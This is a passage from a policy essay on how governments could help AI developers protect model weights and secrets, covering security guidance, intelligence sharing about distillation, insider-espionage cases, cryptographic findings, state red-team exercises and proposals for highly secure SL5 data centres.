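|---|---|---|---|---|
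| Ordinary protection, no guidance | $90 million | 2% | $437 million | 0.45% |
| Ordinary protection, with guidance | $66 million | 1.4% | $311 million | 0.32% |
| Expensive protection, no guidance | Nothing | 20% | $3.5 billion | 4.5% |
| Expensive protection, with guidance | $207 million | 14% | $2.7 billion | 3.2% |

Guidance does a lot of good here for the cost of producing a document. With ordinary protection, the expected loss to everyone falls from $2 billion to about $1.4 billion. With expensive protection, guidance gives a company that would have spent nothing a reason to start spending. The remaining risk falls by about 29% in both cases, because the risk left at the company's best level of spending is √(v / Lα).

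But the company still falls far short of what would be best for everyone. With ordinary protection, it cuts its budget by $24 million because each dollar now buys more protection. Doubling α is also a generous assumption for a developer with an experienced security team.

Secrecy limits how far public advice can raise α. The 2024 guidance is labelled for unrestricted sharing, so foreign intelligence services can read it. An agency that described a rival service's secret method would reveal that it had discovered the method. Public guidance therefore tends to cover attacks defenders already know about, and is least useful against the eight methods RAND considered beyond the ability of weaker attackers. It helps most at the lower security levels, where developers already have commercial reasons to protect themselves.

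There is little evidence that organisations have adopted this guidance. When the NSA announced its data-security guidance and the October 2026 practices, it urged organisations to adopt them but gave no figures for how many had adopted earlier advice. Developers' security has apparently improved since RAND's 2024 study, but nobody has shown that official guidance caused the improvement.

CISA's own experience suggests that knowing good practice is only part of the problem. In May 2026 the agency learned from a reporter that some of its cloud access keys were in a public code repository. The researcher who found them had sent nine unanswered emails. CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and that it had no response plan for this kind of incident, so it had to write one while dealing with the leak. Six days after publishing that account, it joined four allied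 agencies in advising software companies on how to receive such reports. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) found that nearly every failure CISA described matched a recommendation in the new guide.

Practice also varies widely among organisations with access to the same advice. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes recent simulated attacks by CISA staff on two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for a test. At one, CISA staff took over several workstations and spread through the network without the security team noticing. The other detected the first intrusion and isolated it. Two cases can't show how common either result is, and they are weak evidence about AI developers, but they do show why an agency needs to test defences to know whether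 anyone has followed its advice.

The agencies get only a partial view from incident reports. CISA encourages private organisations to report voluntarily. A rule based on a 2022 law would make reporting mandatory for critical infrastructure, but it was still under White House review in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The October practices also rely on developers to volunteer information about control incidents that no law requires them to report.

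Testing and follow-up would take expert staff, and the NSA may have few to spare. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency expected to start reorganising in October around five mission centres. According to Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década*, a former official said the agency was begging former staff, especially leaders, to come back. It was unclear whether the new units would replace existing ones.

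Developers also have no general duty to follow the guidance, although the government sets binding standards for national security systems. Courts could create some pressure to follow it. A National Law Review article predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. It also predicts that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A developer that ignored the practices could then face higher damages, which would raise L in the model, but only up to what the company could pay.

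On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that leading companies in technology and other critical sectors were responsible for providing secure services. The agencies promised substantially more engagement to help the companies do so. The statement was based partly on disclosures by AI developers of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. After consulting the developers, the agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Consultations like this need a private channel, because a published document only conveys information from the agency to the company, and only what the agency is willing to make public.

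## Intelligence sharing and counterintelligence help

In a private briefing, an agency can tell an AI developer things it would never publish, such as which foreign intelligence service is trying to break in and how. Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, adds investigations and arrests. The state contributes secrets and legal powers, and the developer usually receives no money.

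### What a state can find out

A frontier developer can hire excellent security staff and buy commercial threat reports. The companies that write those reports rely mostly on what they see on customers' networks and criminal forums, so they learn about attacks that have left traces. An intelligence agency can also intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications, break into its computers and recruit its officers, most of which would be illegal for a private company. The agency may then learn which developers the service is targeting, what tools it plans to use, and which employee or supplier it hopes to go through.

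Knowing how attackers plan to get in lets a developer buy more protection with the same security budget. Suppose a foreign service could enter a developer's network by any of ten routes, and the developer can afford to close only three. If it guesses, it has a 30% chance of closing the route the attackers have chosen, but if an agency names that route, the chance rises to nearly 100%. The attackers may then switch to another route, so a single warning helps for a while and regular warnings help much more.

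### How a secret reaches a developer

An agency might intercept a message showing that a foreign service has bribed a technician who maintains the cooling system in an AI developer's data centre. If the message names only the maintenance company, an analyst who specialises in that foreign service may not know which developer rents the building, and could file the message without warning the developer.

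If the analyst makes the connection, the agency has to decide who can hear about it. The message is classified because its contents could show the foreign service which of its channels the agency can read. One option is to write an unclassified version that leaves out the source. Anyone at the developer could read it, but a warning like "check who has access to your cooling systems" is so vague that a busy security team might ignore it.

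The other option is to brief someone who holds a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. A clearance requires a government sponsor and a background investigation that can take months, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can get one. The cleared person hears the full details but can't repeat them to uncleared engineers, even those who would have to act on them. The developer also has to act discreetly, because if it suddenly bans the technician, the foreign service may work out how the agency found out.

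Most warnings probably stall when an agency decides whether to share them, because its incentives favor withholding. An agency that shares too freely may lose a source that took years to develop, but if it shares too little and a thief takes a company's weights, most of the loss falls on others.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests a partial solution in which agencies share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities, even when they can't share intelligence that would reveal a source. That would help a developer build better defences, but it wouldn't identify the technician. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models that recommended sharing threat information but put some of its own evidence in a classified annex.

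### Distillation by Chinese developers

On 23 April 2026 the White House publicly promised to share intelligence with AI developers about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The promise came in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported that he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection and of jailbreaking models, or tricking them into ignoring their safeguards.

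The administration said it would tell American companies about such attempts, help them coordinate, work with them on better defences, and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The Chinese embassy objected to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said China's progress came from its own effort and international cooperation (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

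Developers had already discovered a good deal by themselves. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of extracting Claude's capabilities. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* put the total at 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A busy legitimate customer could easily match that, so a developer has to spot patterns across many accounts, and it can see only the accounts on its own service. An agency might be able to tell the developer who ordered the campaign, which resellers supplied the accounts, and whether the same people were also querying rival models.

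*China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory in early September about distillation tactics they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". A public advisory can alert small developers that have never looked for distillation, but it can't safely include the specific intelligence that Anthropic or OpenAI would need. The agencies may have shared more in private.

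Intelligence could help most where a developer's own records show nothing unusual. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent. The customers in those conversations may be genuine, and the developer never sees the later sale, though an agency that watches the buyers might see it.

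Developers already have a strong commercial reason to stop others from using distillation to make cheap copies of their models, so distillation is not the most obvious gap for the state to fill. The public also has an interest in preventing it, because distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly.

The state also has remedies that companies lack. A developer can close accounts, but the attackers can open new ones. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would require the government to assess these attacks and publish a list of those responsible. The bill would also authorise sanctions against those responsible.

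### What developers share with each other

Other developers hold some of the missing information, and they can share it without the government's help. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). For example, a member that discovers a network of fraudulent accounts can warn the others before the same people target them.

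The forum can't intercept foreign communications, search a suspect's home or make an arrest. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, isn't a member. Because sharing is voluntary, a member can benefit from other companies' reports while saying little about its own embarrassing failures.

Legal uncertainty may discourage even willing members from sharing information. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to an agency could become public. Without clear answers, a cautious lawyer may block a report that the security team wants to send. This guidance would cost the government very little.

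There is some disagreement about whether AI needs a new organisation for sharing threat information. Meserole preferred to strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster, although he runs one of those channels. CSET raised a bipartisan Senate group's more ambitious idea of an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those other industries already have. A new centre could include smaller developers and suppliers that are outside the forum, but it wouldn't by itself make the NSA more willing to release secrets.

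### Screening employees

An agency will be reluctant to share secrets with a company that may employ a spy. Personnel screening is meant to reduce that risk. It could look for false claims in a job application, hidden work for a competitor, unexplained income, debts that make someone easier to bribe, or undisclosed ties to a foreign government. A company can check court records, references and its own access logs. The state can also check whether a person appears in its intelligence files.

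Checks at hiring are not enough. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trained AI models. They said he joined in 2019, began stealing about three years later and uploaded more than 500 files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. If that account is right, a check in 2019 would have found no wrongdoing because the thefts had not begun.

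US law prevents an AI developer from simply applying the NSA's staff rules to its own employees. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars American employers from favouring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricts discrimination based on national origin. Another law stops most private employers from using lie detectors.

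The state is also limited in what it can tell an employer. The NSA generally needs a court order to target the communications of a citizen or permanent resident, and privacy rules restrict how it passes on their names when they appear in other intercepts. An agency might therefore have doubts about an employee that it can't share with the company.

Even accurate screening produces many false alarms, because spies are rare. Suppose five of a developer's 5,000 employees work for a foreign service, and a check catches four of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 104 people, of whom about 100 would be innocent. If foreign contacts are among the warning signs, many of those 100 will be foreign nationals or people with family abroad.

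Developers depend heavily on foreign-born researchers, who could take their skills to a rival or another country if they felt under suspicion. A developer could limit this harm by screening only people with access to its most sensitive assets. If 200 people could reach the weights, the same check would wrongly flag about four of them. This is another reason to limit access to the weights, though doing so doesn't protect secrets that come up in meetings.

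### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching a conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a hidden recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). OpenAI concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier and went to the FBI.

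On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

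The complaint did not allege spying for a state. In a later court filing, prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also said he had used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

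None of this proves that a government directed Alfozan. His lawyers pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. According to Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned about espionage but did not say it was state-sponsored. A judge initially refused bail. By 25 November Alfozan was free on bond, and his lawyer said he "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

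In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of spying for Saudi officials while he worked at Twitter. The officials wanted to identify critics on the platform. The case makes a similar attempt to recruit an employee of an AI developer plausible, but it isn't evidence against Alfozan.

In the public account, OpenAI warned the government rather than the other way around. OpenAI paid for the search that found the device and used its own AI models to work out where it came from. The FBI then used powers that no company has, including those to arrest Alfozan and search his home and phone. OpenAI and the FBI also coordinated the timing of his dismissal to protect the investigation. It is not public whether American intelligence agencies already knew about his alleged Saudi contacts.

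The conference room where executives held sensitive discussions had no security camera when someone planted the device, a weakness that took no secret intelligence to fix.

### When the secret is a research result

Bugged meetings are especially dangerous when a secret is short enough to say aloud. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in cryptography used across the internet while testing models they had not yet released. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

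On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods rely on different mathematical problems, which experts expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The NSA called the threat significant. Its joint statement with other agencies that day said the threat was not immediate and widespread, but the two descriptions are compatible. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A message sent today could become readable in a few years.

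Outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. An American official said it was different from the theoretical research that Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but said there was no immediate danger.

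The NSA had to persuade people to replace weak encryption without telling attackers which methods to study. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods not approved for national security systems, without saying that anyone had broken them. Listing several methods reveals less to attackers than naming one, but it also gives the owner of an ordinary website less reason to hurry.

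According to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA asked the companies to pause such work and leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about a similar report (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). In their statement, the companies argued that continued testing gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

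Small teams are easier to screen, and each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. The value of secrecy depends on how close other countries are to the same discovery. A leak would give them a large advantage if they are years behind, but a fast upgrade matters more if they are only months behind. The NSA is better placed than the companies to judge this, though it also reads foreign communications and so has its own interest in who knows about weak encryption.

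A leak would mostly harm people other than the developers, because banks, governments and internet users all rely on the same cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A presidential order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Unless those dates are made earlier, the two companies will need to protect the details for years, and their security assessors reportedly placed them at or just below SL3.

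## Secure facilities and hardware that only a state could build

An accurate warning about a foreign intelligence service helps a developer only if its defences can stop the attack. Stopping the best-resourced state operations requires SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, which no developer has reached. The most expensive proposal for state help is a national programme to make SL5 possible, including secure data centres that the government would own.

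### Why companies can't reach SL5 alone

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that meeting its requirements would probably take help from the national security agencies. At SL5, the weights would stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model was in use. Nobody could enter the room unsupervised. Critical software and hardware would come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. An attacker would face eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4.

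A rich company could buy much of this. Gekker and colleagues argue that only a government has the authority and abilities to provide the rest, including air-gapped sites (sites with no link to outside networks) in secure locations and counterintelligence against foreign infiltration. The claim about air gaps seems too strong, since a company can disconnect its own building. The case for needing a state is stronger for vetting staff. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers, tried to design a private substitute for government clearances. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, describes five tiers of vetting and monitoring. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

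Estimates of how long SL5 would take differ widely. RAND's 2024 study said only that some of the work could take years. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while Gekker and colleagues expect it to take at least five years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that companies or governments can already build SL5 sites with proven technology. But those sites would only run finished models, which is called inference. A developer that wants to train, study and sell models at SL5 has a much harder task.

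### What the 2025 programme would pay for

In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a plan for a national "sprint" towards SL5, written by people who had also worked on RAND's 2024 study. They wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies over two to three years, but thought each part would be worth doing on its own.

| Part | Who would act | What the state would provide | Product |
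|---|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, DARPA | Auditing methods, research on rewriting and verifying code | Tools that find flaws and replace unsafe code |
| Hardware | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department, CISA or CAISI | Research, technology transfer, test laboratories, supply-chain maps | Chips and clusters that resist tampering and eavesdropping |
| Personnel | CISA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI | Screening procedures, guidance and technical support | Vetted staff and tighter access to weights |
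| Facilities | Pentagon, Energy Department, CAISI | A feasibility study, pilots and full data centres | Government-owned SL5 sites |
| Security operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies | Attack exercises, threat reports, faster clearances | Lists of weaknesses to fix, and warnings |

A leading AI company may depend on billions of lines of code, far more than people can check by hand. The NSA and CISA would improve methods for auditing that code and share them with developers and large cloud companies. DARPA would fund tools that replace insecure components without breaking the program. It would also fund formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification, though a proof doesn't cover attacks that the specification left out. IFP wants tools that companies can use without specialists, because few people know how to write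 such proofs.

Some government agencies already have anti-tamper technology, which protects a device from someone who can physically open it, but they have been reluctant to share it. IFP proposes that they license or release some of it, and that the government help manufacturers build it into ordinary products. This could save companies years of research, but it would also give foreign states more opportunity to study the technology and find ways around it.

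Current commercial chips have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate main processor to keep other programs out of their memory, so an attacker who controls that processor may get further than SL5 allows. Chipmakers also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. New security features take years to develop, and an AI developer can't add them to chips it has already bought.

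IFP also wants the Commerce Department to trace components from factory to data centre, and suggests a reserve of critical AI parts similar to America's petroleum reserve. Stockpiled AI chips would lose value much faster than oil does. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends discouraging data-centre owners from buying Chinese components, partly through conditions on export licences.

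The personnel measures would probably require changes to employment law. IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for special screening rules in a sensitive industry. IFP also suggests that the few employees who could undermine a system alone might one day need personal protection from foreign agents.

### From a feasibility study to full-size data centres

IFP wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against an operation that a state treats as a top priority. IFP's plan for such a facility has three steps.

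CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would begin with a feasibility study of which existing sites they could convert, what a new building would need, what legal powers it would require and who should run it. Electricity supply may narrow the choice of site. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centres and three retired plants, and most had only moderate potential. Two of the three best were Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Both belong to the nuclear weapons complex, so they already have guards and cleared staff, although RAND ranked them on power, not security.

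The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then fund small pilots that run models but don't train them. Running a finished model is much easier to protect than training one, because researchers constantly change training code and a large training run moves huge amounts of data between machines. A finished model can run on fixed software, with only questions going in and answers coming out.

Suppose a facility physically limits its outgoing connection to one megabit per second. Sending out a copy of a model whose weights take up two terabytes would take about 185 days, but answers could still leave at roughly 20,000 words per second, which is plenty for a small group of users. However, a training run spread over several sites could not exchange two terabytes of updates through such a connection. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible under their rules, and they speculatively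 suggest carrying encrypted storage devices between sites once a day instead.

RAND's 2026 design for an inference site uses data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. One diode could carry questions in and another answers out, so that an intruder couldn't use either connection for two-way communication with the machines. The site would also have fixed software and very limited physical access. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices in working out how to protect an AI data centre from a state. They accepted intermittent service and delayed answers, ruled out networking and kept on-site staff to a minimum. They found that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside".

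A chatbot company couldn't serve millions of customers from a facility this secure. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilots. According to IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. A company that spends billions on training could afford either, but it would have few paying customers for what it built. That may explain the lack of private investment better than the construction cost does.

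The pilot would also serve as an emergency shelter for a model found after training to need much stronger protection. But the weights would already have spent weeks or months on the developer's ordinary systems, and moving them to a vault would do nothing about a copy someone had already stolen. RAND's 2024 study made the same point about less secure copies kept elsewhere. The shelter would work best if the developer moved the weights as soon as training ended and deleted every other copy, which would mean giving up most commercial use of the model.

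Under IFP's 2025 plan, if the pilots worked, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead the construction of full-size SL5 data centres, at an estimated cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them jointly with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors manage government property. The Pentagon would provide physical security and the intelligence agencies would look for spies. Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and specialised builders would take part.

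The 2026 proposals put more weight on small pilots. Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos* after Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. The paper proposes that agencies and industry test the feasibility and cost of advanced security at a small inference site, and that the NSA's AI centre offer voluntary threat detection to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. IFP's 2026 report proposes a prototype at SL4 or SL5 for sensitive government work, and suggests that AI companies, chipmakers or cloud companies donate the hardware. It still expects the government to build on a larger scale eventually.

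### Preparing SL5 without using it yet

IFP accepts that strong security slows people down. It proposes developing the tools and sites now and deciding later whether to use them. In the meantime, developers could carry on as before.

The argument depends on the long time it takes to build secure facilities and hardware. Suppose that in January 2029 a developer finishes a model that can do most AI research by itself, and the government decides the model needs SL5. If work starts then and takes five years, the model will be exposed until 2034, when it will probably have little value left to protect. The Task Force's goal is to reach SL5 within six months of the decision, provided the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place.

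Suppose the state spends $50 million on a pilot and there is a 10% chance that it will ever need it. The pilot pays for itself if, when needed, it prevents more than $500 million in expected losses. In the earlier invented example, where a theft costs society $100 billion, the pilot would have to reduce the chance of theft by more than half a percentage point. A pilot seems worth buying on those numbers, but it would prepare the state only to run a model securely, not to train one.

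Preparing to train at SL5 affects decisions that companies are making now. Thiergart and colleagues focused their first draft on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to arrange, because nobody can add them quickly in an emergency. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of new sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners can't upgrade them to the necessary level. Developers would have to pay for some security features in advance, without knowing whether anyone will ever decide to train at SL5.

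Even if SL5 is available, someone has to decide to use it, and a developer in a close race will be tempted to keep putting that off. IFP left open whether the state should require developers to use it, pay them to use it or leave the choice to them.

### Attack exercises by state teams

Ordinary security companies can test a developer's defenses against criminals, but they can't fully imitate a leading intelligence service. IFP's 2025 plan proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They would also try to enter buildings, deceive employees and see how far someone with an insider's login could get. The developer would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

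The state's best attackers would test a developer's defences and give the developer a list of the weaknesses they found. CISA already carries out test attacks on critical infrastructure organisations that request them, but IFP envisages much more advanced methods. The exercises would be most useful for testing defences against the eight attack methods that RAND considered beyond the reach of weaker attackers.

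The same reluctance that limits intelligence sharing would limit these exercises. An agency might be using a zero-day to spy on a foreign government. If it used the same flaw to test a developer with good monitoring, dozens of engineers could learn how it worked, and the agency would then have to tell the software's maker or leave the developer exposed. RAND's 2024 study noted that using a valuable flaw even once risks losing it for other operations. The NSA would therefore be tempted to test developers with its second-best tools. The CIA's role is also a problem because American law bars the agency from internal security functions.

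Passing the tests would not prove that a developer was safe. If attackers had a 20% chance of succeeding in each quarterly exercise, the chance that all four in a year would fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a developer could easily have a perfect record and still be quite vulnerable. A real top-priority operation could also last for years, whereas an exercise would probably last a few weeks. Similarly, IFP's 2026 report acknowledges that a mock contest to test technology for checking how others use AI chips can't reproduce what the strongest states would do in earnest. The developer would learn much more from a successful attack, because it would reveal a specific weakness to fix.

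### Training methods need different protection

Data diodes and slow connections do little to protect training methods. The connection that would take 185 days to leak a set of weights could transmit a 1,000-word description of a new method in about a twentieth of a second. An employee could also leak the method from memory.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which outsiders could obtain such methods. The experts they consulted thought many of the ways involving people were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Employees may reveal a method in a conference talk or a chat with a friend, even if no spy has recruited them. To protect its methods, a developer must first secure the model weights to a suitable level, partly because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods behind it. It must then add further measures.

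Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person knows only what they need. Suppose a developer has ten important methods and 1,000 researchers who know all of them. A spy among the researchers could steal all ten. If the developer divides the researchers into ten teams and tells each team about a different method, a spy could steal only one. But no researcher would then know enough to notice that any of the 45 possible pairs of methods worked well together, and much progress in research comes from such combinations.

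At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add shielded offices for separate teams, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock weights away while its researchers do other work. The state could lend shielded buildings and vet employees, but researchers would still miss out on ideas they would have had if they could talk freely.

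The Task Force's building rules follow the US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms where people handle secrets. How much of those standards applies depends on what the developer wants to protect, and this affects the price of a national programme. A site designed to stop the theft of weights and encryption keys needs fewer measures than one that must also protect training methods and resist sabotage. IFP's facility plan is designed mostly to protect the weights, although any full-size site that trained models would also contain the training methods.

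### What had been built by late 2026

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, these sites must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a requirement close to RAND's definition of SL5. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST were to lead the writing of new technical standards, with help from industry.

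A year later, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft in which NIST and CAISI staff examine the threats to computing equipment in AI data centres and make basic recommendations. It leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative, so it omits much of what makes SL5 difficult. The draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines and was open for public comment until 25 September 2026. NIST guidance doesn't automatically apply to national security systems, which would presumably include data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies.

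Other publications from 2026 suggest that little was in place outside government. In June, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommended that the government set basic cyber and physical security requirements for AI data centres. Later in the year, IFP wrote that no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5 and recommended a government prototype. The most detailed public design for an SL5 site came from RAND, which paid for the work with its own income and philanthropic gifts.

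None of this rules out a secret facility. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have good reasons not to announce where they keep their most sensitive models, and part of their spending is classified. But even a finished government site would protect only the copies inside it. If the developer kept the same weights at SL3 for its commercial customers, a foreign intelligence service would attack the developer instead.

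### Cost, slower research and obsolescence

Whether the cost is reasonable depends heavily on scale. In the invented example with a $100 billion loss, a $345 million inference site would be worth building if it reduced the chance of theft by just over a third of a percentage point. A $30 billion programme would have to reduce it by 30 points, but the starting risk was only 20%, so the programme would cost more than it saved even if it made theft impossible. Its supporters would have to show that the possible loss was above $150 billion, or that the risk was higher.

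That comparison makes the larger programme look somewhat worse than it is. Much of the $30 billion would buy chips, power and buildings that somebody would have paid for anyway, so the relevant figure is the extra cost of making them secure. If security accounted for $6 billion, the programme would need to reduce the risk by only six points. IFP's 2025 plan does not separate the cost of security from the rest, so the feasibility study is the most useful thing to fund first.

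A bigger doubt is whether SL5 would work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone. IFP quotes the team behind RAND's 2026 design as having "high confidence" that such a site could keep weights secret and unaltered for five years. Nobody can check that judgement until someone builds the site and lets a state team attack it.

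Concentrating valuable models in a few government buildings could also create new targets. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the concentration of value in sites that train frontier models as unprecedented. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March. Iranian state media claimed that one of them, in Bahrain, was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A site in Missouri is much harder to reach, but a saboteur might only need to cut off its power or cooling, without getting past the protection around the weights.

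The objection that SL5 would slow research is strongest for training. RAND's interviewees disagreed most about measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The Task Force tries to limit the disruption by keeping weights in small, strictly controlled enclaves and letting other research continue on a larger isolated network. Researchers would still lose direct internet access and have to wait for new code to pass tests before running it near the weights. An inference site avoids most of these problems because it doesn't change how models are trained, but it also doesn't protect a model during training.

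Both the buildings and the secrets inside them can become obsolete. A site with custom equipment and fixed software may not suit the models developed five years later, and rivals will learn to build similar models without stealing anything. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and methods improve, so more and more actors have a reason to acquire it. IFP's 2026 report says that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. If that is right, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost at most $10 million to match two years later.

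IFP also estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. Weights stolen on the day training ends would save a Chinese developer most of those eight months, while weights stolen a year later might save it nothing. A secure site could still be useful for many years by protecting one new model after another. But the protection is most valuable during training and just afterwards, and the cheap inference sites would provide it only after training.

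## Government testing of models before release

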